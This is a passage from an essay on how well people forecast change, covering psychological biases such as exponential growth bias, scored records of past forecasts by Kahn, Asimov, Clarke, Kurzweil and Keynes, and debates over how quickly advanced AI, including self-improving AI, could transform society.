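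*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) shows how both sides could be partly right. The study followed two groups of young adults, 155 students for a year and 203 others through the four months around their graduation. The students expected to change only for the better. On average, they underestimated how much they would change and overestimated how much they would improve. Those who got worse made the largest errors. On one personality measure scored out of 100, students whose scores fell by an average of 12 points had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of about 8.

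The students also remembered less change than had really happened, so Jarrett's worry about exaggerated memories did not come true here.

The size of the effect may still be overstated, because people answer the same question a little differently on different days. This variation looks like change when researchers compare the first survey with a later one, but it affects a prediction less when people make it in the same sitting as their first answer. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires. When they gave each one twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.92 for the longer questionnaire and 0.80 for the shorter. The longer one, which produced more consistent answers, was also the only one of their six measures that did not fit the general pattern. MIDUS measures life satisfaction with a single question, so day-to-day variation could account for much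 of the gap between 0.82 and 0.97.

The illusion may also be partly Western. For *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), Guo and Spina gave a personality questionnaire with a seven-point scale to 76 students in Britain and 99 in Macau. The British students recalled an average shift of 1.75 points over the past ten years and expected 1.05 over the next ten. The Chinese students recalled and expected almost the same shift (1.20 and 1.17). In later experiments, Guo and Spina traced the difference to how distant the past felt. Chinese participants felt closer to their earlier selves and remembered changing less.

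The evidence supports a fairly modest conclusion, that Western adults expect to change less than they remember having changed and tend to overlook changes for the worse. How far their predictions fall short of reality depends on what they are predicting. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much people in general change between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans ranked most characteristics in roughly the right order. But they rated personality traits as more fixed than almost anything else, although these traits change about as much as health, income or self-esteem. They also expected too much change, relative to the other characteristics, in most measures of how people see themselves and their lives, including loneliness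 and life satisfaction.

### Ten doublings

A quantity that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold. The first five doublings bring it only to 32 times its original size, and the last one adds half the total. Someone who saw only the first doubling and extended a straight line would expect it to grow 11-fold over the same ten steps.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiments on how people estimate exponential growth in 1975. In one, they gave people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for the figure five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual in their experiments for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor daily experience with growing quantities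 helped.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the guesses. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at every step, e^b is 2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue the series as though it grew by about 15 percent per step, and after ten more steps they would expect it to be four times as large. Raising α to 1.1 brings the expected growth to about tenfold, which is still a hundredth of the truth.

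More data doesn't correct the error, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. The error became considerably smaller when Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, presented the same process as a falling quantity, much as one might give the land available per person instead of the number of people. People don't have difficulty with trends in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

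Many people assume that compound growth follows a straight line. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over forty years. Someone who made this mistake with a $10,000 deposit earning 7 percent a year would expect to have $38,000 at the end, when they would actually have about $150,000.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponentials, and it extrapolates to systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, but it offers no experiment on what people expect. Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner ran two such experiments, with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), participants tended to underestimate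 AI, and they rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Bad arithmetic alone wouldn't explain the second finding. Meikle thinks people don't want machines to be cleverer than they are, and so conclude that it won't happen.

The same article shows how easy it is to get these numbers wrong. It puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion, but the true figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

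An experiment of this kind can show that people's expectations fall below a growth curve, but it can't show that the curve is right. If METR's time horizon of 27 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years and reach about 27,600 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work. Most people would intuitively reject that figure, and people are bad at doing this sort of sum by intuition. They could still be right, because the doublings may stop.

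Knowing about the bias doesn't tell anyone when growth will slow. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and found that the fastest growth was already over. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one of their own. By November, METR was reporting that growth had become faster, contrary to their S-curve.

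### Believing that other people are getting worse

People sometimes imagine too little change, but they also see change where there seems to be none, which makes their errors harder to correct for. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected decades of opinion polls and found that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining. Americans had been telling pollsters this for about seventy years.

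Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about how people were behaving at the time. Pollsters had asked, for instance, whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before, or whether they had recently helped a stranger. If morality had been falling for seventy years, the answers should have become steadily worse, but they hardly changed. The slight rise in cooperation among strangers in American experiments is also evidence against a decline.

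This is good evidence against a large decline in everyday decency, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. People's idea of what counts as respectful treatment may have shifted since the 1960s, and their survey answers would not show it. Questions about ordinary kindness also don't cover everything people mean by morality. Someone who thinks divorce is wrong could look at the same decades and see a real decline.

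Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two familiar biases. Bad behaviour attracts more attention than good, especially in the news, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. If so, the illusion should weaken where people have better information or no memories at all, and it did. Participants did not see the same decline among people they knew personally, and they thought the general decline had begun around the time they were born.

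In *Folk Theory of Social Change* (2009), the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues described beliefs they found among Australians. In this view, societies develop naturally from traditional communities into modern ones, and people become more capable but also colder and less moral. In later work, Kashima, Paul Bain and others asked people to picture society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or success in limiting climate change. The best predictor of support for the change was whether people thought it would make others warmer and more caring. Expected technical or economic progress mattered less.

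The folk theory only partly fits the measurements. Abstract reasoning improved for most of a century and trust among Americans fell, but homicide in England also fell, contrary to the theory. It is better understood as a ready-made story that people apply to whatever change they are asked to imagine. The story makes the future easy to picture, whether or not the picture is accurate.

### From a person to a society

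These findings do not apply equally well to forecasts about societies. The end of history illusion applies least well because, as the lifts illustrate, a society's average can stay the same while everyone in it changes. People who underestimate how much they will change may therefore still be right about their country.

The reverse can also happen, because societies change partly by replacing their members. A woman of forty might correctly expect to hold the same opinions at eighty, yet she could be badly wrong about what politics will be like then, when many voters will be people who are now children or not yet born. Studies of how individuals predict their own lives would not detect that mistake.

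Exponential growth bias should transfer better, since the experiments concern the shape of a curve and it hardly matters what the curve measures. Anyone who judges the growth of an economy or an epidemic by eye is likely to guess too low. Professional forecasters can use a calculator to avoid the mistake Wagenaar's participants made, but they still have to choose which curve to calculate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in contests that began in 2021 underpredicted the progress of AI on standard tests. Calculation also corrects only the number, so someone who works out that an AI model could do fourteen years of work may be no better able to imagine an office that uses it.

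The illusion of moral decline is already a belief about society, so we don't have to generalize it from individuals. It mainly concerns the past and present, but anyone who projects the imagined decline into the future will make a forecast that is wrong from its first year.

Together these errors make the feeling of living through unprecedented change hard to interpret. Someone who keeps underestimating growth will be surprised again and again even when it is regular, and may well conclude that it has sped up. Someone who believes that people are becoming ruder and less honest will feel that society is in decline, even in decades when strangers behave much as they always did. Both would feel the same way if change really were accelerating, so the feeling is weak evidence of which situation they are in. An absence of alarm is no more informative, since people who think they have finished changing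 may easily suppose that the world has too.

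## How past forecasts of technology and society turned out

We can test both positions against forecasts whose target dates have passed. People writing in the 1960s about the year 2000 should have done no better than chance if the future is unimaginable, and best on questions about society if human nature keeps the future familiar.

A forecaster's hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Comparing it with random guessing is easy only when each question has a fixed list of answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts whether, for example, a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a forecast like "people will receive television directly from satellites". Someone naming inventions at random would mostly name things that will never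 exist, so a forecaster who gets half of a long list right has done much better than chance. But the list may contain only what every engineer already expected.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 percent were counted as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that this meant an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-highest grade.

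The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. The worst ratings went to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right. Fewer than half were right in each of the other fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence.

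Shortly before the deadline, the economist John Kay described a similar divide in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. Some forecasts failed for reasons other than engineering. Kay pointed out that automated department stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

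Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. That remark is ambiguous, but they printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than 83 percent. If so, they expected at least 83 of the hundred to come true, and about 45 did.

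Nobody polled other engineers in 1967, so we can't tell how much of the list was common knowledge. But nearly half of it came true, so at least part of the future was imaginable.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to score people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for predicting it. He commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to study the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their essays, nonfiction books and interviews for predictions, then hired contractors to mark each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss).

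The results below cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead and leave out the ambiguous group. Karnofsky published figures for all predictions and for those about technology alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture | All |
|---|---|---|---|
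| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |

All three did worse when their predictions involved society. Together, they were right about 51 percent of the time on technology alone and 35 percent of the time on the rest. A simple version of the constancy argument implies the opposite.

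The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constancy argument. Arb dropped every prediction unrelated to technology, so a writer got no credit for saying that people in 2014 would still fall in love. The remaining social predictions were about what people would do with machines they had never seen, which is where knowledge of human nature helps least. They may also have been bolder than the technical predictions.

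The best predictions were impressive, but the same forecasters also made clear mistakes. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read from books on their telephone screens. That year Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Asimov also thought that ground vehicles would hover a foot or two above the road, and in 1949 Clarke had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his successes were safe predictions that something would not happen, such as time travel.

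Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine", which seems reasonable for Asimov and Clarke. He also argues that people who now forecast advanced AI should do better because they put far more work into it. That doesn't follow from these data, since Arb did not measure whether effort improved accuracy.

### From 94 percent to 7

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. The specific dates make them unusually easy to check, but their accuracy score depends heavily on who grades them.

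| Who scored Kurzweil | What they scored | Share they counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Later volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | About a quarter |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade each of Kurzweil's predictions from true to false, and counted "weakly true" as right. Two groups graded the same predictions and their results differed by 12 points, so the results evidently depend a good deal on how generous the graders are. Karnofsky reports that for the 2019 predictions, grades of "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. The volunteers unanimously graded five predictions "false", all of them about virtual reality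 or three-dimensional images. They gave their highest grade to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, which is some evidence of constancy, although the prediction was a safe one.

The programmer Dan Luu, who scored a series of futurists in 2022, thinks even Karnofsky's reading of these results is too generous. Luu averaged the volunteers' marks for each statement and found that only three of the 105 predictions for 2019 rounded to "true". That test is too harsh, because an average can round to "true" only if almost every volunteer agrees. By the same test, just 32 were "false". Most fell in between, as one would expect of forecasts that were partly right or loosely worded.

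Luu's criticism of Arb is stronger. Arb marked as unambiguously right a passage in which Asimov only asked whether computers might make sport less interesting, which no outcome could have proved wrong. Luu would also count near misses as wrong. If every prediction in Arb's ambiguous group counts as wrong, the three writers' combined score falls only from 44 to 37 percent, so lenient scoring does not account for all of their success.

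As a different check, Spicer gave one of Asimov's articles to AI models in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. The models gave seven of ten matched predictions the same score as Arb, but were generally harsher. Ten predictions are far too few to settle anything, though the harsher scoring is consistent with Luu's.

Futurists who grade their own forecasts tend to give themselves high scores. Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 percent, and says he found it sobering to reread Albright's results, which came from an outside panel. As Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can advertise those 20 despite being wrong 96 percent of the time.

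Forecasters can also score highly by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 public bets out of 23, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. That takes good judgement, but it doesn't produce predictions of new technology like Asimov's about the telephone.

Most old forecasts are never checked for accuracy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for long-range forecasts to assess and found that many were too vague. In 1964, for example, experts predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". They also predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions, so the prediction could have come true in any of several decades. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary member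 of the public would have predicted.

Vague forecasts distort the record because later readers interpret them in the light of what happened. Survivorship also makes prediction look easier than it was, because people remember the writer who described a pocket telephone and forget the dozens who described something else. Collections of famous blunders, such as the domed cities and nuclear vacuum cleaners that Pinker laughed at, make prediction look harder than it was. They are also a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often post-war experts were right.

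### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In 1930, with the Depression under way, the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive" countries would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, which implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. His prediction was conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population.

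Neither of Keynes's conditions held. The Second World War began in 1939, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. Yet output per person is now about five times its 1930 level in Britain and six to eight times in the United States, depending on the statistics, with four years of the forecast period left. Keynes had little to go on except compound interest and the record of the previous two centuries. Someone who simply extended the American trend of 1.7 percent a year would have predicted a little over fivefold growth, which would also have been about right.

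Keynes inferred from this growth that the struggle for subsistence would end and that people's main problem would be how to fill their time. His prediction, one of the best-known failed forecasts in economics, was based partly on human nature. He thought people would still need some work to be content, because the habits of countless generations don't disappear quickly. He believed three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us", so he proposed a fifteen-hour week.

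The average American worker put in about 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and puts in about 1,800 now. The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted would come to 780 hours a year with no holidays, so hours have fallen only a third as far as he expected. He also thought people would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a slightly disgusting illness, and few would say this has happened.

If output per hour is seven times what it was in 1930, and a full-time week was then 48 hours, someone working fifteen hours a week today would produce about 2.2 times as much as a full-time worker did then. Poverty alone therefore doesn't explain why the forecast of a fifteen-hour week was wrong. Economists have offered several reasons why so few people choose to work so little.

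**Wants grew with income.** Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, from relative needs, which people feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might have no limit but gave them little weight. A house near a good school is the clearest example of a relative need, because if every family works longer to afford one, the price rises but the number of such houses barely changes. People also want things that did not exist in 1930, including most of modern medicine.

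Higher pay lets people afford more leisure, but it also means they give up more income for each hour they don't work. Keynes considered only the first effect. The second fits the fact that well-paid Americans now tend to work longer hours than badly paid ones, whereas a century ago they tended to work shorter hours.

The gains were uneven, so average output overstates what a typical American household received, especially since the 1970s. That must have kept some people working, but it can't be the main reason people still work as much as they do, because those who gained most did not cut their hours.

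Institutions help determine how long people work. Germans work about 1,340 hours a year, roughly a quarter less than Americans, and produce a similar amount per hour. Edward Prescott attributed the gap between Europe and America largely to taxes, while Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and regulation. Germans presumably care about status roughly as much as Americans do, so insatiable human wants can't explain the 460-hour gap.

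**Keynes's forecast looks much less wrong over a whole life, because people took their leisure in other forms.** They stay at school longer, retire earlier relative to their lifespan and have paid holidays. A hypothetical worker who works 35 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from age 22 to 65, then dies at 85, averages about 20 hours a week from age 18 until death. Someone who worked 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year from 18 until death would have averaged about 46.

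But Keynes was forecasting the working week, and no rich country has come close to fifteen hours. The German figure suggests that institutions account for several hundred hours of his error, and the growth of wants probably accounts for much of the rest. Both were hard to foresee in 1930. It was well known that people want status, and Keynes knew it better than most, but he could not have predicted from this whether they would pursue it through longer holidays or larger kitchens.

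### Pinker's predictions after a quarter of a century

Pinker was writing about the year 3000, but several of the changes he discussed were already under way in 2000, so we can check his forecasts against what has happened so far.

| What Pinker expected | What has happened | Could it have failed by now? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will not make the schoolroom obsolete | Right | Yes |
| Computers will adapt to people by understanding speech and recognising faces | Right | Hardly, since he gave no date |
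| E-mail and online shopping will not turn people into permanent shut-ins | Right as worded | Only in an extreme case |

The forecast about schools is the best of the three. Other people were predicting the opposite, and the pandemic provided an accidental test in 2020, when governments closed schools and most lessons moved to screens. In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about a third of a year's learning. Illness and upheaval at home must have caused some of that loss, but pupils should have lost less if children with computers could educate themselves. Almost every school also went back to classrooms as soon as it could. However, forecasts that an existing institution will continue, like this one, are the easiest kind to get right.

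People now unlock their phones with their faces and talk to software that mostly does what they mean. Pinker got the direction right, but dictation programs were already on sale when he wrote. Kurzweil made a prediction on the same subject that was specific enough to be proved wrong. He said in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, but most people still type.

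Pinker's claim about company is the hardest to judge, because he didn't say at what point convenience would stop winning over company. Online sales have grown from less than 1 percent of American retail trade in 2000 to about 16 percent now, but that point could be either of those figures, or 90 percent. The reported fall in American socialising doesn't disprove his claim either, although most readers in 2000 would have taken him to be predicting steadier socialising. His joke about transporter rooms packed at Thanksgiving has held up rather well. American airports screened about 3.1 million passengers on the Sunday after Thanksgiving in 2024, a record at the time.

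Near the end of the essay, Pinker made a riskier claim when he listed designing children "from a catalogue" among the preposterous fantasies of futurists. American companies now sell parents undergoing fertility treatment a ranking of their embryos by genetic risk of disease, and some also offer scores for height or intelligence. Choosing among a few embryos is far from designing a child, and the scores are weak predictors, but customers have been more willing to select embryos this way than he expected.

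### Three curves that missed

Some forecasters extrapolated from past trends rather than relying on human nature or their imaginations. The most ambitious example is Henry Adams's law of acceleration, which started from coal output.

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams divided the past into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous one's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. The electrical phase would then last about seventeen years and an "ethereal" phase about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same calculation put that limit at about 2025.

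Both dates have passed. Adams's law could never have worked, because the length it predicts for a phase depends on the unit of measurement. Taking the square root of 300 years gives an electrical phase of about 17 years, but the same period is 3,600 months, and the square root of that gives 60 months, or five years.

His figures for coal were more sensible, but they also misled him. He thought output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. If output had kept doubling at that rate, the world would have mined nearly 6,000 times as much coal in 2025 as in 1900, rather than about eleven times as much.

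A generous reader could still credit Adams with predicting the AI boom of the 2020s. Similarly, Luu describes admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller who say that he foresaw Bitcoin because he once spoke of an accounting system for wealth based on energy. Readers who interpret old predictions this loosely can count nearly any of them as correct.

Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake and set the limit on growth too low. He distrusted curves without a limit, and the S-curve he fitted to the spread of the internet levelled off near 72 percent of the population. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet. Even the worldwide share, which includes countries where many people can't afford a connection, reached about 74 percent in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Modis was right that growth would slow as fewer people remained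 to join. But his limit reflected a time when people went online through desktop computers and telephone lines. Cheap smartphones later brought in people who had never owned a computer, which he couldn't have predicted from the earlier user numbers.

Kurzweil's forecast for computing did better than either, though it was also too optimistic. In 2001 he predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. A leading graphics card from around 2023, at about $1,600, fell short of that by a factor of roughly 50 to 400 per dollar, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At the yearly doubling he had measured, his forecast would be six to nine years early, a fairly small error for a 22-year forecast of something growing so fast.

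He did much worse when he applied the same reasoning to life expectancy. In 2001 he thought medicine was adding almost half a year to it every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. Luu notes that the true annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was not accelerating. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence of how long people in the richest countries could live.

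### Experts against very simple rules

Forecasters today can avoid vague wording by asking questions with definite answers and recording their predictions in advance. They can also compare their accuracy with that of rules that need no expertise, such as "next year will be the same as this year" or "the present trend will continue".

For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues in the Forecasting Collaborative gave social scientists past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The social scientists then forecast each month of the following year. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. On average, these were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The researchers who did better had expertise in the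 subject, based their forecasts on earlier data and used simpler models.

The participants studied people for a living, yet this gave them no general advantage in forecasting, which is a problem for the view that knowledge of human beings makes society predictable. But the success of the simple models gives the constancy argument some support. One of these models just predicts that the latest value will persist, and social attitudes mostly moved slowly, even in the first year of the pandemic. However, a year is a short time, and the same rule would have failed badly on Danish trust or women's employment over thirty years.

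Experts have also struggled to forecast political events. The experts Tetlock studied became less accurate as they looked further ahead, though when Muehlhauser checked the published scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Most of the long-term forecasts in those scores covered only three to five years, although people often cite Tetlock's work as showing that expert forecasts are close to chance after five years.

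In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on technology and global risks with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6 percent.

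Those four surprises all stemmed from the same improvement in language models, so they are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist said 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So forecasters can't correct their forecasts by assuming that everything will happen faster than they think. The pattern looks much like that of the 1960s, when Hudson's futurists underestimated electronics and overestimated almost everything else.

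Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than rules that assumed no change or extended the trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

### What people managed to foresee

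Large totals that change slowly were the easiest to forecast. Muehlhauser's collection includes a forecast from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when it had about 6.15 billion. A forecast from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 3 percent above the actual level of about 370. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overstated the increase by roughly a quarter. Much of the accuracy of such forecasts comes from the amount that already exists when they are made.

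People could also foresee uses of technology where the underlying machines were improving steadily. Kahn and Wiener could describe cheap global communication in 1967 because engineers already had satellites and lasers and were making computers cheaper every year. No similar trend was leading towards human hibernation. Even in computing, people who correctly predicted the uses often misjudged the speed of progress, as the forecasters of 2022 did.

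Forecasters did worst at predicting how people would choose to live once they had the technology. In a 1964 *New York Times* article about life in 2014, Asimov predicted a telephone whose screen people would use to read documents. He also predicted that automation would leave so little to do that mankind would suffer badly from boredom, and that "work" would become the most glorious word in the language. By 2014 people had such telephones, and many used them to answer work e-mails in the evening.

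## What human constancy can and cannot tell us about advanced AI

People who agree about what AI can do today still expect very different things from it. Fisher and Severini trace much of this disagreement to how people read history. Those they call "transformationalists" expect continued development to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many different tasks, and they expect AGI to change society profoundly. The "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations.

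Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists, who think the change is inevitable. Bostrom is a weak one, who thinks it is likely if present trends continue. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves. Strong skeptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. They are close to Vinge on this point, though he thought the future would become unknowable because AI would succeed.

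Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, which depend on whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an obstacle in one field that holds back others, as poor batteries long held back electric cars. Under stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, so each advance takes more effort than the last. In a steady state, innovations keep pace. In the singularity future, each innovation makes the next one easier, and progress compounds.

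The claim that no scientific evidence can settle which future to expect seems too strong. The economy as a whole has recently looked like a steady state or something slower, while computing has looked more like the singularity future. If AI starts to speed up growth in the rest of the economy, productivity figures should show it within a decade or so.

### Does technology wait for people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they think human institutions will determine how quickly those effects arrive. In their original essay, they wrote that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which restates that essay, they argue that AI brings benefits and harms when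 people deploy it, not when engineers develop it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product, and then people and organisations adapt to it. A better model does little to speed up the last two stages.

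People can be slow to adopt new technology. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay in replacing it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

Slow change can still be hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen. They also discuss the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay predicted what 2026 would look like. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Arb found the same divide in the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

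Kokotajlo now works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a September 2025 footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. Thirteen months later, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a near-doubling in the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving, so that condition is no longer remote.

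Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects both enormous change and a familiar life, as David Starr Jordan did at the start of the last century. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, although the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it. He expects people to get used to each wonder and then want the next one. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

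The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this sets a low bar, because people in 1000 BCE did all those things too. He is right that people loved their families and swam in lakes then. A forecast that would have come true in every century for three thousand years can't help anyone distinguish the 2030s from any other period.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse agree that people will go on thinking and deciding at the same speed, and they regard this as the danger. They argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year because it depends on human researchers. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done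 by people. This makes little difference while AI does little of the research, but once its share rivals the human share, growth in total research effort will jump towards the AI rate.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates much faster technological progress by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have taken a much riskier course.

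If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people and institutions would not speed up. They compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a small example from the pandemic. American rules required at least 15 days' public notice of the meeting to consider the Pfizer vaccine, and the meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

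Both pairs of writers therefore believe in human constancy, but they draw opposite conclusions from it because they disagree about whether technology can advance before people approve or adopt it. Sometimes it can't. A company can't sell a new drug, for example, until a regulator approves it. But a company that uses AI to design better AI needs few people's permission, and can make a lot of progress before the public has adopted anything.

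### How fast AI could improve itself

A century in a decade is a guess about the size of the speed-up. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied its shape. Economists usually model AI that improves itself with an equation like this:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

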